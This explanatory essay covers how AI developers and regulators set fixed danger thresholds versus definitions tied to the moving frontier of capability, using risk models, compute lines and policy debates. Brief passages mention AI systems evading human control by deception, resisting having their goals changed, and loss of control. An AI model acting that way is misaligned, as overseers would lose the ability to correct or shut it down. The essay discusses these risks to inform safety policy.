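# Fixed danger thresholds and the moving AI frontier

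## What a danger threshold is and what "frontier" means

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that regulate them, try to identify the models that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. One way is to decide in advance what level of ability would be dangerous, called a danger threshold, and test whether a model has reached it. Another is to place the strictest rules on the most capable current models, which the industry calls frontier models. Both methods select the same models as long as only the most capable ones are dangerous, but they begin to select different ones when other developers' models also reach the dangerous level.

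Suppose a company releases a model in 2026 that can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen. The company judges it dangerous and puts safeguards around it. By 2028 a dozen stronger models are on sale, and nobody calls the 2026 model frontier any more. Its abilities have not changed, so a graduate who gets hold of it without the safeguards will still receive the same instructions. A graduate will also receive them from an unguarded new model made by a smaller company that has only just reached the 2026 level.

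A danger threshold is a fixed level of capability at which a model could contribute to catastrophic harm unless safeguards are in place. The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time, so it moves whenever somebody builds a better one. The first developer to reach a capability level is the leader at that level, any developer that reaches it later is a follower, and the time between them is the lag. For example, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and by that December DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outscored GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts the lag at about seven months. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders learned a year late how short the lag had been.

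Some people acquire a capability without training a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so releasing it gives its capabilities to people who could never have afforded to develop them. Leaks have much the same effect. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) forecast that open-source models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier".

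### How developers write down a danger threshold

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate mitigation (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Most developers do this with capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle such risks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by the leading developers. A capability threshold describes something a model can do and is paired with the safeguards the developer thinks that capability calls for.

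Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, sets a danger threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The safeguards for this threshold include automated filters for dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users can bypass the filters, repeated attempts by testers to defeat the protections, and security measures against theft of the model.

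The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they were above it and the company had put the required safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar rule with two levels, High and Critical. The company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it, and a model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development.

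Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons does not refer to what other companies' models can do. When developers do need a point of comparison, they have tended to use a fixed date. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, reproduces the text of OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which concerns help to novices beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons concerns whether a model can replace scarce expert knowledge, compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The dates matter because if developers compared each new model with the best ones already on sale, a long series of small improvements could carry the whole industry past the dangerous level without any single model appearing to add much.

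A danger threshold is fixed only in the sense that it does not move when a rival releases a better model. Its wording may be revised or imprecise. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to more closely track the threat it was worried about. The blog post on OpenAI's framework points out that the High threshold for biology leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

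Testing whether a model has reached one is a further problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common methods:

- Developers compare the new model with an earlier one that they have already judged safe. If it scores consistently lower on biology tests, they infer that it too is below the threshold.
- They ask experts which skill now stops novices from building a weapon, laboratory technique for instance, and test whether the model can supply it.
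- They have novices carry out a simulated version of the dangerous task, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference in success.

Developers usually rely on comparison with an earlier model to assess models behind the frontier. A new model is probably safe if it is weaker than a safe model, but being weaker than a dangerous model does not show whether it is safe. If the earlier model was acceptable only because of its safeguards, a new model of similar ability needs similar safeguards, however much the field has advanced since.

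### Risk thresholds and compute lines

Capability is a stand-in for harm, which is what people worry about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. Other industries have risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

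A model can be above a capability threshold without being above a risk threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year would try to build a weapon with a model's help, and that this help raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, an increase of 0.2. If the developer shuts out nine of the ten groups, the increase shrinks to 0.02, although the model is as capable as before. A risk threshold of 0.05 extra attacks a year would rule out the first situation and allow the second, even though the model is above the same capability threshold in both.

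Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds better in principle but less useful in practice, because nobody could yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. They recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed the acceptable level. Companies would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues also observed that companies at the time mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can produce thresholds that are too strict, since defences or a lack of willing attackers may prevent the harm.

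A compute line is further removed from harm. It is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a law treats a model as regulated. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is useful because a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it is only loosely related to what the finished model can do, and that relationship weakens as better methods extract more capability from the same compute. The Frontier Model Forum warned that a compute line could miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted compute used only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, never to decide whether a model is acceptable.

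### Two kinds of definition of "frontier AI"

The phrase "frontier AI" came into wide policy use in 2023, and from the start people used it in two senses. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by danger, as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The paper's examples of such capabilities included enabling a non-expert to design and produce new biological or chemical weapons, and evading human control by deception.

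The definition said "could" because the group wanted some rules to apply before anyone had tested a model, and it had no reliable way to predict which models would turn out dangerous. It therefore suggested that regulators begin by assuming that the next generation of state-of-the-art models might be. A model's rank relative to other models would substitute for knowledge about its danger until regulators had seen some dangerous systems. The group expected that regulators would then be able to recognise training runs likely to produce the same capabilities "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance", so the rules would also cover models behind the frontier.

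Some of the 24 authors preferred instead to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for example by using more training compute than any deployed model had used. A regulator could apply that test without first deciding whether a model was dangerous.

The British government instead defined frontier AI by comparison with existing models. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, described general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government held the summit because of AI's potential dangers, but did not include danger in the definition. The introduction also acknowledged that some narrow systems, built for a single task, could be dangerous.

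The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means October 2023, the definition fixes the bar at the level of that month's best models, and any later model that clears it permanently counts as frontier AI. If it means the day someone reads the definition, the bar rises as better models are released. The version that governments and companies adopted at Seoul in 2024 dropped the word, and Koessler and colleagues took this to imply that the frontier changes as models improve.

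The Frontier Model Forum also defines "frontier" by how a model ranks against others. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement of July 2023 defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read strictly, this covers only a model more capable than all existing ones, and only until a more capable one appears. The Forum has since loosened the definition. Its *Our mission* page calls the state of the art "a collection which will shift over time", and for membership purposes a frontier model must outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

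Suppose a company releases a model that crosses a danger threshold, and the model goes into wide use. Eighteen months later, another company releases a model at exactly the same level. The second model does not outperform the first, which has been in use for more than a year, so it is not a frontier model under the Forum's test, even on the day of its release. It is one under the definition by danger. The result is harmless for the Forum, which wrote its test to decide who may join, but a safety rule that used the same test would not cover the second model.

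The two senses were already causing confusion in 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper counted the models behind ChatGPT as frontier AI. The Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research organisation writing for the same summit, counted a model as frontier only if it was among the most advanced and might have dangerous capabilities. It said ChatGPT did not qualify.

Keeping danger and rank apart gives four possible cases.

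| | At the frontier | Behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **At or above a danger threshold** | Astra in August 2026 (possibly Critical for cyberattack) | GPT-5.6 Sol once Astra existed (High for cyberattack) |
| **Below any danger threshold** | GPT-4 in 2023 | GPT-3 in 2023 |

The examples in the bottom row rest on the judgement of Anderljung and colleagues that no broadly capable model up to that time seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Those in the top row come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 7, 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still unreleased, had reached its Critical level. A model at that level can, among other things, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. "Could not rule out" is weaker than a finding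 that the model had got there, but OpenAI tightened its security on the strength of it. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High, a level at which its own framework already calls for safeguards. Astra's arrival did nothing to lower that rating. (By the Forum's twelve-month test GPT-5.6 Sol would probably still have counted as frontier that August, which shows how much depends on the wording.)

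A model can also be dangerous without ever having been near the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues cite a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

It is hard to set policy for dangerous general-purpose models that are behind the frontier, either because others have overtaken them or because they reached that level of capability later. One view is that the same capability is equally dangerous whoever develops it, so safeguards should apply to every model above the threshold. Another is that oversight should follow the leading models as the frontier moves. A third is that the danger of a capability depends on the defences society has built by the time a model reaches it and on what attackers can already use.

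## The view that the same capability is equally dangerous whoever reaches it

The view that danger follows capability, whoever holds it, rests on a short argument:

1. How much a model could contribute to a catastrophe depends on its relevant capabilities and the safeguards around it, not on how it ranks against other models.
2. A leader's model has crossed the danger threshold.
3. A follower's later model has the same relevant capabilities and no better safeguards.
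4. So the follower's model has crossed the threshold too, and is at least as dangerous as the leader's.

Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of those steps. The word "relevant" limits the comparison to the skills the threshold describes. A follower's model could be much worse than the leader's at translation and still match it at planning a biological attack.

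Safeguards change how dangerous a model is in practice, but not whether it has crossed the threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out the usual distinction between inherent risk, the level before mitigations, and residual risk, the level after them. Two models with the same hazardous skills have about the same inherent risk, but their residual risk depends on the mitigations each developer applies.

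Step 1 fits the way developers write thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons, for example, takes no account of rival models. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, also treats risk as increasing with capability, but it treats risk as increasing with a model's reach too. A follower with few customers gives attackers fewer opportunities than a leader with hundreds of millions, although one capable attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

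Step 1 is easier to defend for deliberate misuse than for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. In misuse, a human attacker supplies the intention, so the model only has to be capable. Loss of control also depends on the model's tendencies, such as resistance to having its goals changed, which the Code lists separately from capabilities. Two models equally able to evade oversight may differ in their tendency to do so.

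Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of two rival countries developing AI, gives the argument a mathematical form. Each country's monthly hazard, or rate of catastrophe, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is capability, speed is how fast capability is rising, and S is the country's stock of safety knowledge. The functions h and k are the same for both countries, so at equal capability and speed only safety knowledge separates them. Gan assumes that the follower accumulates it half as fast. After a year, safety research has cut the leader's hazard at any given level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be, and the follower's to about 60%. The follower is then roughly 1.7 times as dangerous at the same capability. It does have extra time to learn before it reaches each level, but with a constant six-month lag, that makes up for the slower learning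 only at levels the leader reached in its first six months. The half-speed figure is an assumption, and a follower that adopted the leader's published safety methods might do better.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument does not establish when followers will arrive, how many there will be, or whether anyone will use their models to cause harm. It also compares the follower with the leader's earlier model, not its current one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a large developer that reaches a dangerous capability, X, first. By the time a smaller company reaches X, the large developer already has an even more dangerous capability, Y. Heim and Pilz conclude that governments should prepare for X to spread and also keep the leaders under especially strong oversight. So a person can accept all four steps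 and still think the leader is the most dangerous developer at any given time.

Forecasting how many others will follow the leader, and how soon, requires further premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) concerns artificial general intelligence, AI with broad abilities that could far exceed those of humans. Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so too. His reasons were that suitable chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He does not derive either number, and the four-step argument does not depend on them.

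How to deal with followers is also a separate question. Yudkowsky concluded that whoever gets there first must use their AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Heim and Pilz recommended developing defences and, in some cases, limiting irresponsible actors' access to computing power.

### The ordering rule and its mirror

To apply the argument, a regulator needs a way to tell whether one model is at least as capable as another. Developers compare new models with an earlier safe model, and Anderljung and colleagues considered a legal version of this comparison. Regulators would presume a model safe if they expected it to perform worse than one known to be safe. The rules would then cover only models that outperform those known to be safe, and the group of regulated models would shrink as regulators learned more.

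If the ordering rule covers models of equal ability as well as weaker ones, it also implies that any model at least as capable as a dangerous one is dangerous. Suppose regulators know that model D is dangerous and that model E is at least as capable. If E were safe, the ordering rule would make D safe too, which contradicts what the regulators know. So E must be dangerous. This applies to followers, since any new model that matches D has also crossed the threshold.

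Some models fall between the two rules. If regulators know that a model scoring 40 on some scale is safe and that one scoring 70 is dangerous, they still have to test a model that scores 55.

Both rules can also give wrong answers, because "more capable" is not a single quantity. Here are invented scores for two models with the same average:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Virology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
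| **Model A** | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 |
| **Model B** | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Suppose a virology score of 60 or more is dangerous. A regulator who tested A, found it safe and compared averages would wrongly presume B was safe. A regulator who started with B would wrongly presume A was dangerous. The ordering rule's mistake lets a dangerous model through, while the mirror rule's burdens a harmless one, so a regulator might reasonably demand stronger evidence before relying on the ordering rule. Comparing only virology scores would avoid both errors.

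*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that a system could do poorly on general tests and still be dangerous in some area. Heim and Pilz give the example of specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts. Such models could help someone make a bioweapon and may need little computing power to train.

Comparing how developers built two models is even less reliable. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that model A might have used more compute and data than model B, while B had a better algorithm or dataset. They thought B might be risky simply because it was different, unless the regulator could tell trivial differences from important ones.

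The EU's Code of Practice contains a working version of the ordering rule with extra conditions. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible or immaterial differences;
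- the developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies is exempt from independent external evaluation. The developer must leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty and know the reference model well. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment. One condition is loose, however, because a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had the full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

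### Why the number of holders matters

Each follower that crosses the threshold adds another holder, meaning a person or organisation that controls a model with the dangerous capability. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled how long a civilisation lasts when many separate people or groups could end it. If there are E holders, and each has an independent chance P of causing the catastrophe in any year, then

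chance of no catastrophe in y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

With an illustrative P of 1%, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%, for three holders and 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, for thirty. The time until a catastrophe becomes more likely than not falls from 23 years to a little over two. If three of the 30 holders were leaders and the other 27 were followers, a rule that eliminated all risk posed by the leaders would reduce the yearly chance only from 26% to 24%.

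These results depend heavily on the assumption that holders are independent and equally careful. The next table gives the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe under other assumptions.

| Assumption | 3 holders | 30 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder has an independent 1% chance | 3% | 26% |
| Each has a 1% chance, but all of them fail together or none do | 1% | 1% |
| Every holder's chance is 0%, or every holder's is 2%, with even odds | 3% | 23% |
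| Three holders have a 1% chance and any others 3% | 3% | 57% |
| Three holders have a 1% chance and any others 0.1% | 3% | 6% |
| All holders share a fixed total risk of 3% | 3% | 3% |

Holders might fail together if they all relied on the same flawed safety method. A single holder's failure is enough to cause a disaster, so correlated failures make it less likely that any disaster happens, but they do not lower the average number of disasters. Thirty holders with a 1% chance each per year would still cause 0.3 disasters a year on average, but with perfect correlation all thirty would happen at once about every hundred years. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines shared failures among safety techniques, where correlation makes disaster more likely because every layer must fail. If a developer layers ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together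 once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation among holders is more plausible for loss of control, since developers use similar training methods, than for misuse by unconnected criminals.

For a given average risk per holder, a catastrophe is more likely when the risk is spread unevenly. If 30 holders each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 26%. If 29 were harmless and the last had a 30% chance, the average would still be 1%, but the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 30%. Sotos noted that if one holder is certain to act, catastrophe is certain, however responsible the others are.

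Economic modellers also face the choice in the last row of the table. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, mostly assumes that a fixed amount of danger is divided among the companies. In the cases calculated with a fixed hazard for each company instead, total risk rises as companies join, although each may develop AI more slowly. Dividing the danger makes sense if new companies take customers from existing ones and the same few criminals choose among all the companies, while adding up each company's danger makes more sense if each training run could go wrong separately.

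Who counts as a holder also matters. Sotos counted only people who could obtain a weapon and deliver it, so he estimated about two holders for nuclear weapons, even though weapon designs are comparatively well known. By the same standard, a small company with a dangerous model but no malicious users adds little to the risk of misuse, while releasing one open-weight model could create thousands of holders in a day. Models that help with AI research can raise the number further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that their spread would let more actors develop frontier AI and make a coordinated pause harder.

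Finally, adding up holders assumes that later holders still matter after the leader has gone ahead. In Gan's two-country scenario, both countries pause for 24 months and then resume. The chance of a global catastrophe is 7% if the danger ends everywhere once one country has safely developed AI better than any human scientist, but 79% if the other country still has to go through the same dangerous period. The inputs are illustrative, but the result depends mostly on whether the leader's success would protect everyone from the follower.

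### Danger may rise gradually

One objection to the argument is that danger increases smoothly with capability, so there is no threshold to cross. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models hazard as rising smoothly with capability and coming from two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and step hazard comes from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows.

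The argument also holds if danger rises smoothly with capability rather than in a sudden jump, because a follower with the same capability and safeguards is as dangerous as the leader was. People can then choose where to draw a line, as they do with speed limits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1% a month. For a given amount of safety knowledge, that cap corresponds to a particular level of capability, and the permitted level rises as safety research advances. Without any protection, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as a similar cap would allow, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times.

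Gradual improvements in skill can also have sudden practical effects. Some researchers have argued that sudden jumps in AI abilities are a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, since a car either crashes or it doesn't. Suppose making a weapon takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it succeeds in 82%.

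The objection does show that models just below a threshold can still do harm. Thirty of them may together be more dangerous than one model just above it. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, which helps with both this problem and measurement errors.

Step hazard raises a harder question, because a follower trains a model at a level that somebody else has already reached. If the leader has published what it learned about such models, their properties are partly known, and the follower's step may be less dangerous. Gan gives the follower the full step hazard. That seems reasonable when leaders keep their findings private, or when the follower's model differs enough from theirs that the findings may not apply.

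### What counts as the same level

Another objection is that step 3 of the argument may have no clear meaning. A model may fail a dangerous task in a chat window and succeed once it can search the web and run code. Its score also depends on how hard the testers try. The thresholds themselves are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had defined only one of its thresholds, the one for automated AI research, in fairly precise numbers, and the company had not indicated how it would measure that one.

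The usual reply is to test both models under the same realistic conditions. The EU's Code requires testers to draw out at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could, and to give the model tools that match those it will have in use. Testers should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If both models are tested this way, "the same level" has a definite meaning. A low score from a small company's hurried test is not good evidence that its model is weaker than the leader's.

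Anderljung and colleagues warned that people may find new ways to enhance a model after its release, which would change its assessed risk. A model that was safely below the threshold at release could therefore cross it years later if people gave it better tools, even without further training.

Safeguards are harder to compare than capabilities. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts, while people who download an open-weight model can remove its protections. If a follower admits only a few vetted users, its model may be above the threshold but less dangerous in practice than the leader's. In that case step 3 is false, and the only part of the conclusion that still holds is that the follower's model has crossed the threshold.

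## The view that oversight should follow the leading models

Someone can accept that a follower's model is as dangerous as the leader's was and still want regulators to concentrate on the leaders. Regulators have few expert staff and know least about the newest models, and rules that a large company can easily follow may put a small one out of business. On this view, the law should cover only the most capable models of the day and stop covering older or weaker models as better ones arrive.

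### Why watch the leaders

New abilities in general-purpose models usually appear first in the most capable ones. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) therefore considered models beyond the current frontier the most important for regulators to cover, since their dangerous capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. In spring 2026, for example, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were so good at attacking and defending computer systems that the companies gave access only to selected organisations, to speed up the repair of vulnerable software (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). The case for focusing on the frontier is weaker for specialised models, which can be dangerous without being near it, as the drug-discovery system was.

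Oversight of the leaders is also cheap, because few companies can afford to build the most capable models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Only a few firms could do a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so complying would cost them a small fraction of their development spending. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* makes a similar point about an Illinois bill that requires outside audits of the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill, which suggests they did not expect it to cost them much.

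A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Suppose complying costs $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion, but a quarter of the budget of a startup that spends $20 million. Covering more models would also spread a regulator's staff more thinly. Sexton counted seven frontier models in May 2026. A hypothetical agency with 100 testers could assign 14 to each of those models, but if it had to cover 200 models, each tester would be responsible for two.

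Belfield assumed that progress would keep requiring ever more computing power, and acknowledged that significantly better algorithms would make the argument much less compelling. If developers behind the leaders can reach a dangerous level cheaply, watching a few rich companies will still be cheap, but it will cover less of the danger.

Testing the leading model also gives early warning. Suppose evaluators find that it can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, and a dozen other models reach the same level a year later. The test would have given governments a year's notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument for the transparency laws that the company supported in 2025. He argued that if developers disclosed their tests and reported serious incidents, the public would see risks as they emerged, and legislators could use the evidence "to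 precisely target the most concerning risks".

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it when the later models arrive, which is the second, easily overlooked step of Amodei's argument. If the only law in force covers the leading models and its threshold rises with them, regulators will know what the twelve later models can do but have no authority over them.

### Keeping the category small

In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation think tank in August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that the legal definition of frontier AI should change as the frontier moves. When governments first chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, no model on the market had crossed it, but Maldonado warns that it is now "on course to capture a couple hundred". She calls excessive coverage "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing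 close to a catastrophic risk. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She says the category should stay focused on "the relatively small number of models whose capabilities warrant exceptional regulation".

She also worries that a compute threshold covers too little. Developers can now reach a given capability with less training compute than before, or distill a large model into a small one by training the small one on the large one's outputs. Two models with identical capabilities may then face different rules because only one is above the threshold.

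Maldonado's two aims, a definition based on capability and a small category, can conflict. Suppose five models can guide a graduate through making a pathogen in 2026, and 60 can do so in 2028. A definition based on that capability would cover all 60. To keep the category at five, the government would have to leave out 55 models it knew could do the same thing, and models with identical capabilities would again face different rules. Her position is consistent if she expects only a few models at a time to be dangerous enough to need special treatment. If that forecast is wrong, regulators will have to choose between a small category and one that covers all the dangerous models.

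David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too far below the leading models. Anthropic had written a draft safety bill with that threshold, which was circulating in Congress in October 2026. Sacks's reply on X, quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), opened "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and that the costs would favour rich laboratories over smaller rivals.

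The word "eventually" matters because the draft may exempt startups until they grow large. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of the company's published proposals. Those proposals, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, exempt developers below certain levels of revenue and research spending.

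Sacks's comparison also leaves out whether models near 10^25 FLOP are dangerous. If the leading models are far above a danger threshold, a model trained with a hundredth of their compute may be above it too. Sacks must also assume that models near 10^25 FLOP are safe, which becomes less certain as developers get more capability from the same compute. The objection about cost still holds, because small companies would pay proportionally more even if their models were dangerous. That is a reason to make the rules cheaper for them or help them comply, but it justifies exempting them only if the danger is small.

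Sacks does not want heavy regulation of the leaders either. In August he argued that government approval before release would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Fortune's columnist replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite all the rules they must follow. This example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is little evidence of what AI testing would cost a startup. By September Sacks supported the narrower measures of transparency standards and audits, provided that the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report.

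### Lines above, at and below the frontier

Heim and Koessler describe three compute thresholds that a regulator could set. A lower threshold covers everything that a higher one does, so the table lists only what each adds beyond what the higher ones cover.

| Position of the line | Range in mid-2024 | Models it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the frontier** | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | The next generation, whose abilities nobody has yet seen |
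| **At the frontier** | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | The best existing models, which may already show warning signs |
| **Below the frontier** | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Weaker models whose full abilities remain uncertain |

A threshold above the frontier lets regulators concentrate on the few models most likely to be risky, but they may miss dangerous models that already exist. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order set such a threshold, at 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at the frontier also lets governments check developers' claims that their current models are safe, and ensures that every company at that level tests its models. Heim and Koessler put the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in this category. A threshold below the frontier gives a wide margin of safety but burdens many companies whose models later prove harmless.

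As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold falls relative to it. The 10^26 FLOP threshold was above the frontier in 2024, and in February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to cross it, according to Maldonado. If Sacks is right about the leading models, the 10^25 FLOP threshold was at the frontier in 2024 and is now well below it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler called a threshold below the frontier "very cautious", but thought it could become justified if society did not adapt quickly enough to more capable models. Whether 10^25 FLOP is too low in 2026 therefore depends partly on how well society has adapted, which the threshold's distance from the leading models does not measure.

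The EU's law seems to require a moving threshold. Its strictest rules apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Heim and Koessler thought this arguably meant the most advanced models at any given time, because lawmakers who had a particular date in mind would have named it. On that reading, the European Commission would have to update the threshold of 10^25 FLOP as the frontier advanced. A legislature could also make the threshold move automatically, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far.

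Heim and Koessler gave reasons for both raising and lowering a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Better defences are a reason to raise it, and so is evidence that the models just above it are safe. Regulators might also raise it because cheaper computing had brought too many small companies above it, but Heim and Koessler warned that this would mean accepting more risk, since cheaper computing does not make a model safer. Following Sacks's argument about startups would also mean accepting more risk, unless the models that escape the rules are harmless.

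### A model that drops out in 2027

Suppose a law covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. In 2025 the largest model has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 2 × 10^25. One company has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen. The law obliges the company to filter dangerous requests, protect the model's parameters from theft and report serious incidents. By 2027 the largest model has used 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold has risen to 10^26. The company no longer has any of these duties because its model is now below the threshold, even though the model can still do everything it could in 2025.

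The developer may keep its safeguards anyway, or it may drop the filters to save money or publish the parameters. A bigger gap is that a company that first reaches the 2025 level of capability in 2027, using less than 10^26 FLOP, never comes under the law. By then the law may miss a dozen models as capable as the one it covered in 2025.

Defenders of a moving category can reply that in 2025 nobody could be sure what the model would do in the hands of millions of users, but by 2027 two years of tests and incident reports have given governments a much better idea. Governments have also had time to prepare, for example by tightening checks on orders for dangerous DNA or stockpiling treatments. Heim and Koessler also thought that a given capability might pose less risk as society became better at managing it. Experts would then do better to focus on models that nobody understands yet.

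Whether the reply works depends on what people have learned in the two years. If the model has turned out to be harmless, regulators should release it from the rules, even if it is still the best in the world. If it is dangerous but society now has defences that work, releasing it is also reasonable. If it is dangerous and the defences are inadequate, releasing it is a mistake. The model falls outside a purely moving category in all three cases, because the line depends only on how much compute the leaders have used.

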